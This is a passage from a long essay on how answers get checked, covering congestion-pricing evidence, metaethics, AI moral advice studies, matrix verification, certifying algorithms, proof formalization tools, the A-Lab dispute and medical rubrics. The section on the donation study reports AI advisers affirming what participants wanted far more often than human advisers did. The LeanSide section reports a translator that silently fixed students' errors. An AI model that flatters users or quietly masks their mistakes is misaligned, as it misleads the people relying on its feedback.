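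|---|---|---|
| Cornell | First six months | 22% lower (average daily maximum) |
| Columbia | First year | About 13% lower |
| City Health Department | First year | No significant difference |

According to the Health Department, vehicles produce roughly 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions. If their share in the zone is similar, 11% less traffic should reduce the particles by only about 1.5%, and even a complete ban on vehicles couldn't reduce them by 22%. Vehicles probably account for more of the pollution in central Manhattan, and traffic jams make it worse, but the larger estimates still look too high. In its announcement, Columbia stresses that the 13% decline closely matched the drop in traffic, but one would expect a match only if vehicles produced nearly all the particles.

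The city overstated its result in the other direction. Almost none of the measured changes were statistically significant, according to Spangler (2026), *Congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*. The health commissioner concluded that air quality "was not any different because of congestion pricing" (Mass Transit, *NYC Health Department releases Congestion Relief Zone air quality study results*). But a study can easily miss an effect as small as 1.5%. More monitors and more years of data should narrow the range of plausible effects, so the obstacle is again cost.

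Other changes that coincide with a policy can also mislead researchers. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that ambulances in the zone responded faster after the toll began. But the fire department had also started requiring ambulances to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would distort an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. The researchers avoided this problem by using a comparison based on the zone's boundary.

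Evidence from other cities helps because they are unlikely to have had the same coincidences. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) reviews studies of tolls in Singapore, London, Stockholm and Milan, all of which found less traffic in the priced area. In Stockholm, traffic fell by about 20% during a trial in 2006, and the reduction lasted after the toll became permanent. We can therefore be confident that tolls like New York's reduce traffic, even though nobody can observe New York in 2025 without its toll.

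### What the estimates leave open

An earlier version of the study by Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting what the city does with the revenue. Most of this came from small time savings on the many uncharged trips outside the zone. Calculating such a total requires converting time into money and adding up different people's gains and losses.

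Suppose an executive values saving ten minutes at $12 and a cleaner values it at $3. Each pays the $9 toll and saves ten minutes, so he is $3 better off, she is $6 worse off, and the city has $18. The $18 has only changed hands, so the total gain is the $15 of time saved. If the city spends at least $6 of its revenue on buses that benefit the cleaner, nobody loses. If it spends everything on a station she never uses, someone who only adds up dollars will approve, while someone who gives priority to the worse-off will object. Researchers can measure how much people would pay to save ten minutes and who uses the station, but they can't determine from those measurements which of the two rules is right.

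Evidence about who gains and loses has the same limitation. According to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025), Cook and colleagues found that speeds, if anything, rose most in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods. Joseph and colleagues found that visits to Manhattan from low-income neighborhoods fell by 4.31%, while visits from high-income neighborhoods didn't change. If both are right, people in poor neighborhoods have faster roads but go to Manhattan less. Whether that is fair depends on how much each change matters.

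### Wicked problems

In 1973, two professors at Berkeley argued that planners can never test their solutions the way scientists can. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrast "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as where to build a freeway or how to reduce crime. They list ten properties of wicked problems, and five of these bear directly on checking:

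- Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the king is in checkmate, but planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Many people are entitled to judge them, and none of these people can set the rules for everyone else.
- There is no final test, because a policy's consequences continue indefinitely and later ones may outweigh the benefits seen so far.
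- Every attempt counts. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it.
- Defenders can explain away bad results. If crime rises after a city hires more police, they can say that it would have risen even more otherwise.

The last two are much less true of the toll than of a freeway. Stockholm held a trial before making its toll permanent, and New York could end its toll quickly by turning off the cameras. The defense of the police is a claim about what would have happened without the extra officers, which natural experiments can estimate. Researchers could test it by comparing the city with similar ones that hired no extra police, though Rittel and Webber treat it as an unscientific excuse.

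A policy can have endless consequences and still be checked in part. The same is true of a heart drug. Nobody can trace all its consequences, but a trial can show whether it prevents heart attacks within five years. Planners can make similarly limited predictions, for example that traffic will fall by at least 10% in the first year.

Rittel and Webber also conclude too quickly that policies can't be correct or incorrect. A question can have a right answer even if nobody has the authority to settle it. Nobody had the authority to decide whether continents move, for example, but they do. Rittel and Webber's argument is strongest on values. They point out that there is no accepted theory of which distribution of income or opportunity is best, and there still isn't one half a century later.

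Vermaas, in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, replies that the difficulties arise from how institutions make decisions, so better methods of analysis won't remove them, and that planners should treat public opposition as an opportunity to learn. This is good advice, since opponents of a toll may know about a night shift or a bus route that the planners overlooked. Learning from them makes a plan better informed, but it doesn't test whether the final compromise is right.

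### What a missing checker means for ethics

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Finlay's *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (2007) surveys the main positions in the debate over realism. Prabhpal Singh defines moral realism by three claims: moral judgments can be true or false, some of them are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. The other positions in the table reject at least one of these claims.

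| Position | What makes a moral claim right | What a missing checker means |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks | There is a right answer that people may be unable to find, and a unanimous panel can be wrong |
| Constructivism | The result of a suitable procedure, such as what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society | The procedure is the checker, but nobody can carry it out perfectly |
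| Error theory | Nothing, because moral claims try to state facts that don't exist | A perfect checker would reject every claim that something is wrong |
| Expressivism | In its simplest form nothing, because moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval | There is no moral fact to check against |

The last two positions are forms of anti-realism, and they put moral questions in the third case, where there is nothing to find out. Realists have to say that the answer either would take too much work to find or is impossible to find. Some believe that moral facts are natural facts, for example about what makes people's lives go well, so research on well-being could settle at least some disputes. Others think that we perceive right and wrong much as we see colors, a view that *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes. But people who disagree about a color can measure the wavelength of the light,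 and they have no such instrument for wrongness. A realist can also be a skeptic and think that moral facts exist but nobody knows them. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) points out that one can doubt moral knowledge without doubting everything else.

For constructivists, the right answer depends largely on the procedure used to reach it. People who didn't know whether they were the cleaner or the banker might well agree to a toll if the city spent the revenue on buses. But constructivists disagree about the right procedure, and two procedures may lead to different verdicts on the same toll. Someone would then have to choose between the procedures.

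The absence of a checker is therefore no argument for anti-realism on its own. All four positions can explain it.

### How would we recognize a moral expert?

If moral facts are independent of us, some people are presumably better than others at finding them. Yet most people would find it odd to hear someone say, "I have no idea why eating meat is wrong, but an expert told me it is." They wouldn't find it odd if the claim were about a car's brakes. Sarah McGrath develops this into a difficulty for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). One way to explain the difference is that moral expertise has no independent check:

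1. To recognize experts in a field we don't know, we need a record of their verdicts that we can score without their help. Anyone can look out the window to see whether a weather forecaster was right.
2. We can score moral verdicts only by comparing them with other moral verdicts, either our own or somebody else's.
3. Those verdicts are just as much in doubt. So even if moral experts exist, we have no neutral way of finding out who they are.

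This explanation doesn't deny that there are moral facts, so a realist can accept it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that deferring to others on moral questions seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no more likely than we are to be right. The two explanations fit together, since without a checkable record we would have little reason to consider anyone more reliable than ourselves.

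Philosophers sometimes claim that their training makes their moral intuitions more reliable. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes the usual comparison with mathematicians and physicists, whose judgments we trust even when ordinary people's are unreliable. But mathematicians have to test their hunches with proofs, and physicists have to test theirs with experiments. Moral philosophers would need a similar test before the comparison could show that their training works.

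Moral judgments can be partly tested. Many moral arguments rely on ordinary facts. Someone who opposes paying kidney donors because it would reduce donations is making a prediction that may be false. Bias can also be detected. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding that irrelevant emotional details shifted language models' moral judgments by more than 30%. If adding such a detail reverses a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, much as contradictory outputs reveal a bug in a program.

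We can check a moral adviser against clear cases. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, so we needn't trust an adviser who denies it. But such a test is easy to pass, and passing it may be weak evidence that the adviser can answer harder questions well. The agreed answers can also be wrong. Many educated people in ancient Greece considered slavery obviously acceptable and would have failed an adviser who condemned it.

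### An inconsistency and what to do about it

Suppose that Maria holds three views about getting around New York:

1. It is unfair to charge rich and poor people the same price for traveling in the city.
2. The $9 toll is unfair, because rich and poor drivers pay the same.
3. The subway fare is fair, although rich and poor riders pay the same.

The first view implies that the subway fare is unfair, which contradicts the third. Maria doesn't need a theory of fairness to see that at least one of the two must be wrong, but she can't work out from logic alone which one to give up. She could accept that both charges are fair or that both are unfair. She could also look for a relevant difference, such as that the city used to let people drive in for free but has always charged for the subway. Her new principle would be that it is unfair to start charging everyone the same price for something that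 was free.

Maria can test the new principle on other cases. It implies that a flat charge for plastic bags is unfair, and that the toll would have been fair if the city had introduced it along with the first cars. If she finds either of these hard to believe, she has to revise something again. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. To reach it, a person may revise a principle or a judgment, depending on which they find more convincing.

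Reflective equilibrium can reveal errors, but it can't show that the result is correct. Someone who thinks both charges are fair and someone who thinks both are unfair can each be consistent. So can a racist who applies his principles without exception. Like consistent forecasts, consistent moral views can all be wrong. Constructivists may reply that moral truth consists in what people would believe after a sufficiently thorough process of this kind. They would then need a reason to expect people who start from different judgments to reach the same beliefs.

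### Mathematics has unproved axioms too

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that justifying ethical claims is more like justifying mathematical ones than people think. A proof only shows that a theorem follows from axioms, and nobody proves the axioms themselves. Mathematicians accept an axiom because it seems evident or because it leads to results they already believe, which is a kind of reflective equilibrium.

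Some argue that if unproved principles don't make mathematics a matter of opinion, they don't make morality one either. One such principle in mathematics is the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of nonempty sets, you can pick one member from each. This sounds obvious, and many useful theorems depend on it, but it also implies that you can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some mathematicians rejected the axiom for this reason, but most accepted the strange result. Mathematicians also disagree about a question on the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute the answer Georg Cantor proposed in the 19th century, and there is still no agreement on whether the question has a true answer.

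One objection is that we trust mathematics because it works in science and engineering, where bridges designed with it stay up. This strongly supports arithmetic and calculus, but no bridge depends on how disputes about the more exotic axioms are settled, so it can't be the whole reason for trusting those axioms. A second objection is that mathematicians agree far more than moral philosophers do. They agree on nearly all of arithmetic and on what follows from given axioms, but people also agree on many moral questions, which they rarely notice because there is nothing to argue about.

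The most serious difference is that mathematicians don't have to settle a disagreement about axioms. In ordinary geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to it. In other geometries, there are many or none. Mathematicians can study each geometry and say which one they are using. A city council could correctly find that the toll is fair by one standard and unfair by another, but it would still have to decide whether to charge drivers.

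Clarke-Doane agrees that this is the difficulty. Responding to another philosopher's defense of realism in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), he grants that realism is "cheap" but insists that the underlying problem is about action rather than truth. If he is right, the three cases leave out the possibility that a question has several true answers, one for each standard, and that none of them settles what to do.

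### Would more information end the disagreement?

Giving people more information and time to think may help tell the cases apart, but the test is imperfect. If people disagree only because nobody has paid for a study, they should disagree less once they have read one. Continued disagreement among well-informed, careful people suggests that the answer is out of reach or doesn't exist. However, people may converge for reasons unrelated to truth, such as conformity or a persuasive speaker, and they may fail to agree on a real fact because the evidence is poor.

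People can change their minds about a moral question without moving closer to agreement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments. This doesn't show that reasons can settle moral disputes, because such reversals can leave a group more evenly divided. If 60 people favor a policy and 40 oppose it, and 30% of each side switch after hearing the case against their own view, the split becomes 54 to 46. The study also had no comparison group that received the arguments from a person, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

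In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a real £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average donation was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences weren't statistically significant. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the amounts varied about equally in all three groups, with a standard deviation of roughly £24, so discussion didn't make the donations more alike. But the conversations lasted only four or five minutes, and people can give different amounts without disagreeing about ethics.

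By the researchers' count, the advisers also almost never challenged participants openly, and 87% of the AI advisers and 47% of the human ones affirmed what the participant wanted to do. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

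Experts have had much longer to think, and they still disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for ethical advice in medicine. An ethicist rated possible actions by how well they fulfilled four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and the program derived a rule that reproduced her judgments. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from ethicists who disagreed. Yet medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, principles and even whole ethical frameworks.

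This evidence is too thin to sort moral questions into the three cases. A more practical approach is to settle the factual parts of a question first and see how much disagreement remains. For example, if two council members agree on what the toll does to traffic, air and poor residents' budgets but still vote differently, measuring these effects further probably won't resolve their disagreement.

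### When people prefer AI's moral advice

Several studies have compared moral advice from AI and humans by having people rate it. In the first study in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and rated GPT-4's higher than the human ones. The human evaluations came from university students, not experts.

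Danica Dillion and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the paper's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also includes a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to take such research with a grain of salt.

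In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of his style, and their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The raters found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to conclude much from this.

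In a second experiment, 642 people read the dilemmas. Before seeing any advice, some said they would rather consult the AI in 27.4% of cases. Others read both replies and picked the more useful one. They chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases when they knew who had written each reply, and in 53.7% when they didn't. The replies were the same in both conditions, so knowing who wrote them made people about seven percentage points less likely to choose the AI's.

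Ratings like these measure acceptance. Measuring how well the raters check advice would require their true-pass and false-pass rates, which nobody can calculate without knowing which advice is right. Meincke and colleagues show that people find AI's ethical advice as useful as an expert's. They conclude that AI can provide ethical advice of expert quality, but they define quality as perceived usefulness. They also acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the result they reported to style.

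People may also prefer advice that agrees with them. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that participants considered the AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than the human ones, but also more likely to agree with them and reassure them. The more agreeable an adviser seemed, the less manipulative participants thought it was. To test how much this matters, researchers could write two equally polished replies to the same dilemma, one recommending that the person tell the truth and the other that they stay silent. If most readers rated whichever reply they received as highly correct, they would be accepting contradictory answers.

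One alternative to ratings is to check whether AI models raise the points that trained philosophers consider relevant. Zhu and Lazar used a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When leading AI models wrote their own lists, they included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the models reason about morality much better than earlier tests suggested. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller and weaker model, covered 86%, so the measure hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Another language model also did the scoring. And two people can list the same considerations for and against a toll and still disagree about how much each one matters.

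## New checkers: certificates, simulators and automated laboratories

Many answers are hard to check only because the obvious check is to redo all the work. In such cases, people can sometimes find a shortcut or ask the producer for evidence along with the answer. If the answer is about the physical world, they can also have a computer simulate the experiment or a robot perform it. A better checker still can't settle a question that has no right answer.

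### Checking a product without multiplying

Many scientific programs spend most of their time multiplying *matrices*, which are grids of numbers. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the standard method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a trillion if *n* is 10,000. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check a result. If somebody claims that *AB* = *C*, the checker does the following:

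1. Fill a column *r* with *n* random zeros and ones.
2. Compute *Br*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Compute *Cr* and compare. If the two columns differ, reject *C*.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only *n*² multiplications, so a round takes about 3*n*², or 300 million in this case. The test never rejects a correct product, because *A*(*Br*) always equals (*AB*)*r*.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example in which a memory fault swaps the two columns of the product:

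$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-6\\1&6\end{pmatrix}\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&6\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

An older method compares the sums of the rows and columns. It always misses this error, because swapping the columns doesn't change the row sums and both columns add up to 12. In Freivalds' test, *r* = (1, 0) gives *A*(*Br*) = (5, 7) but *Cr* = (6, 6), which exposes the error. Choosing *r* = (0, 1) also exposes it, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't.

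Each round misses a wrong *C* at most half the time. If *C* is wrong, *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some column *j*. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of the two possible values of *r<sub>j</sub>* can cancel that entry's effect. The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, just under one in a million, and they take 0.6% of the work of redoing the product. This guarantee holds for every possible error, even one chosen by a producer who knows exactly how the test works, provided they hand over *C* before the checker picks *r*.

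According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper about running language models on other people's computers, the test takes as much work as the calculation when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single column. But if the same matrix is used many times, the checker can do the part that takes the most work once and reuse the result, as long as *r* stays secret. Rounding makes even correct results differ slightly, and a checker that tolerates these differences will also miss small errors.

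### Programs that prove their answers

Freivalds' test needs only the answer. A *certifying algorithm* supplies a certificate with every answer so that the user doesn't have to trust the program, as Mehlhorn and Schweitzer explain in *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*.

Suppose you want to seat 200 wedding guests at two long tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarreled with. If a program finds a seating plan, you can check it against the list of quarrels, but if it reports only that no plan exists, you have to trust it. A certifying program would also give you evidence, such as a ring of five guests in which each has quarreled with the next and the last with the first. Neighbors in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the first, third and fifth guests end up at the same table, but the first and fifth have quarreled. You only have to confirm the five quarrels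 to know that no plan exists, however long the guest list is. Any ring with an odd number of guests rules out a plan in the same way.

Mathematicians call this problem two-coloring a graph, and the ring an odd cycle. *Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) describes how a program can find an odd cycle. The program seats one guest, puts everyone that guest has quarreled with at the other table, and does the same for each newly seated guest. If two people at the same table turn out to have quarreled, it traces each of them back through the guests who determined their seats until the two trails meet. The tables alternate along both trails, so the trails contain an even number of quarrels in total. The quarrel between the two people closes the ring and makes the number odd. With three tables, a seating plan is still a short certificate that the guests can be seated, but nobody knows a kind of short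 certificate that works in every case where they can't.

The software library LEDA shows how much certificates can help. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) recalls that an early version contained a program that sometimes wrongly reported that a network couldn't be drawn without crossing lines. Around 1995 the developers began rewriting all the algorithms to produce certificates. By 2010, nobody had found an error in any of the graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

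One of the programs that check the certificates was wrong, although the developers had considered these checkers too simple to contain mistakes. It was supposed to confirm that a program had formed as many pairs as possible from a list of permitted pairs, but it never checked that the pairs were on the list, so it might have accepted unlisted pairs from a faulty program. Researchers found the mistake when they tried to prove the checker correct. They succeeded for three checkers, though for translations of them rather than the original C++ code. They estimated that proving the 330-line pairing program itself would have taken several person-years, much more work than proving its checker.

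### Checking single steps of an argument

Most arguments don't come with certificates, and translating a whole argument into Lean may be too much work or impossible. *Partial formalization* is a compromise in which a system turns individual steps into formal claims, tries to prove or refute them, and reports which steps it checked.

FaithSieve (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A language model splits the proof into small steps and picks out those that look suspicious, along with a few that precede them. It translates these into Lean, and a second check scores each translation for faithfulness. Other software then looks for a formal proof of each step or of its negation. If it finds neither within ten minutes, the system treats the step as inconclusive, not wrong. The system then combines the results into a verdict on the whole proof.

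In one example, a proof contained the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14 and concluded that *a* = 4/3. FaithSieve produced a Lean proof that *a* is not 4/3. In their commentary, Wang and colleagues say the right value is 4/5, but this is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* = 8/5. Lean had checked only the claim that *a* is not 4/3, and a reader who sees "verified by Lean" next to an explanation needs to know which sentences Lean checked.

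Experts had marked 550 proofs by the older model GPT-4o as right or wrong. The table compares FaithSieve, which is built on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 simply reading each proof and giving a verdict.

| Problems | Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 8 of 197 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 8 of 197 | 14 of 153 |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 4 of 70 | 22 of 130 |
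| University | FaithSieve | 6 of 70 | 9 of 130 |

Here, formal proof reduced false rejections but not false passes. This is probably because mainly the steps that the model finds suspicious go to Lean, so Lean can clear a step that the model wrongly suspected but rarely checks one with an error that the model missed.

The check for faithfulness is weak. Experts judged 115 of 135 translations faithful. The check had accepted 105 of those, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. So 89% of the translations it accepted were faithful, hardly better than the 85% for all translations. FaithSieve also used 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as GPT-5.4 alone. The extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a test with a smaller model, a majority vote of 241 separate verdicts used about as many tokens as FaithSieve but identified the first error,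 or its absence, in 51% of cases, compared with 61% for FaithSieve.

LeanSide, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, gives students feedback on their linear algebra proofs. It translates each step into Lean, then translates the Lean back into English without referring to the student's text, so the student can check that the translation matches what they meant. In *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 137 proofs from sessions with 23 students. The system marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. It rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but the proofs averaged more than eight steps. At that rate, a correct eight-step proof has more than a one-in-four chance of at least one false rejection, if the errors are independent.

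Unfaithful translations were rare for correct steps (18 of 1,038) but common for wrong ones (22 of 117). If a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, for example, Lean rejected the statement as ill-formed, and the translator tended to correct the mistake until Lean accepted it. LeanSide therefore distorted students' reasoning most often where they needed the feedback. Guo and colleagues report that only one faithfully translated wrong step passed, because the system took it for a repetition of a known fact and didn't check it. This count leaves out any mistakes that the translator silently corrected. The students were a fairly good safeguard, and agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations.

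Guo and colleagues also cite attempts to formalize reasoning about tax, law and medicine. Suppose a tax credit is available for a child who is under 17 at the end of the year and has lived with the taxpayer for more than half of it. A system could formally check that a child born in March 2010 is under 17 at the end of 2026, and that 190 days is more than half a year. It couldn't prove that the child lived with the taxpayer for 190 days, or decide whether weeks at a boarding school count. A useful report would mark both calculations as checked and leave the other two points to a person.

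### Simulators and robots

A simulator checks claims about the physical world by calculation instead of experiment. It can reduce cost and delay, and screen thousands of candidates before anyone mixes a chemical. An automated laboratory runs real experiments with less human labor and can start them in the middle of the night, but each experiment takes as long as before, such as the four hours a powder has to spend in a furnace.

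A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, combines the two. Its researchers start with compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published recipes then suggests how to make each one, and robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and examine it with X-rays. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at characteristic angles, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify the compound. Machine-learning models use this pattern to estimate how much of the powder is the target compound. If the target makes up less than half, the laboratory tries another recipe.

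The calculations tend to get the size of the crystals slightly wrong, so A-Lab has to correct the simulated X-ray patterns before comparing them with real ones. Among its targets, a compound's predicted stability had no clear connection with whether the laboratory could make it, though nearly all the targets were predicted to be stable or close to it. The researchers traced three failures to errors in the calculations. But a failed attempt doesn't show that a prediction was wrong. Most of the failures involved reactions that were too slow, and people obtained two more of the targets by regrinding some of the products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

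### The A-Lab dispute

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (November 2023) that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. They were making two separate claims, that the powders contained the target compounds and that nobody had made those compounds before.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon wrote on social media that the paper had "very serious problems", according to Chemistry World. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then proposed a fuller analysis, which became *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It discusses the quality of the X-ray analysis and a problem with the predictions. In a predicted compound, two metals might occupy alternating positions in the crystal.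 In a *disordered* version, the same metals are scattered at random over those positions. The database used to choose A-Lab's targets describes only ordered versions, because the calculations can't represent a position that is filled by different metals in different parts of the crystal. A compound already known in its disordered form can therefore look new. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this had likely happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

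Gerbrand Ceder, whose group runs A-Lab, replied with more evidence that the compounds were present. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement", meaning a better analysis of the X-ray patterns, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve (VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*).

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the remaining 40 successes and declaring the other 4 inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. The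 PubMed Central copy still gives 41 novel compounds in its one-sentence summary.

The correction largely supports the claim that A-Lab made its targets, although the same team did the new analysis. It doesn't show how many of the 36 compounds are new. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. That is reasonable for testing whether a recipe works, but a known compound can also count as a success. Better X-ray analysis alone wouldn't fix this, because someone also has to compare the product with all previously reported compounds.

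Reliable readings matter more when a lab makes repeated attempts, because each failed attempt is another chance to record a false success. A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30% of them produced their target. If the software wrongly identified the target in 2% of failed products, a target with six failed recipes would have an 11% chance of at least one false success.

Predictions still far outnumber experiments. The 2026 review *From prediction to realization* reports that AI had predicted millions of materials to be stable, but people had made only several hundred of them. At the pace of its 17-day run, A-Lab would try about 1,200 targets a year, so a million would take roughly 800 years.

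## New checkers: rubrics, model judges and debate

A robot can test whether a powder contains the right crystal, but not whether medical advice is complete or an essay is well argued. Experts can judge such work, but too slowly to grade the many thousands of attempts needed to train a model. Developers therefore turn the experts' standards into a list of criteria, have another AI model grade the work, or have two models debate before a judge.

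### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each with points, for grading an open-ended answer. One of the largest collections is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer wouldn't contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. An answer gets 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

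Good rubric criteria are narrow. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs a model to write rubrics whose criteria each have a yes-or-no answer and contain the actual facts. For example, the model should write "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value." For risky decisions, one criterion must check that the answer doesn't recommend anything dangerous.

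Suppose a patient asks what to do about a missed dose of warfarin. Answer A says only to take it as soon as possible if it is still the same day. Answer B says this too, asks when the dose was due and suggests telling the clinic, but adds that a patient who remembers only the next day should take two tablets. Apart from the last criterion, which is HealthBench's, this rubric is invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
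|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to tell the clinic about the missed dose | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent care | 5 | No | No |
| Asks when the dose was due | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 7 | 7 |

The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could get. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't,

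$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Both answers score 7/20, or 35%, although A is merely incomplete and B could cause serious bleeding. Adding up points lets good advice make up for dangerous advice. If the penalty for the double dose were 10 points instead of 8, B would fall to 25%, so the ranking depends on a number that somebody chose. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set these weights by hand without a transparent rationale. One could instead fail every answer that contains a dangerous recommendation, but then a single grading mistake would be enough to fail a good answer.

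A single answer can have a negative score. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and raises a negative average to zero.

A rubric is also a partial specification, because it can only penalize mistakes its author thought of. Agnoli's team used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries included it. That figure excludes harmful claims that no physician had anticipated.

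Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts for this.

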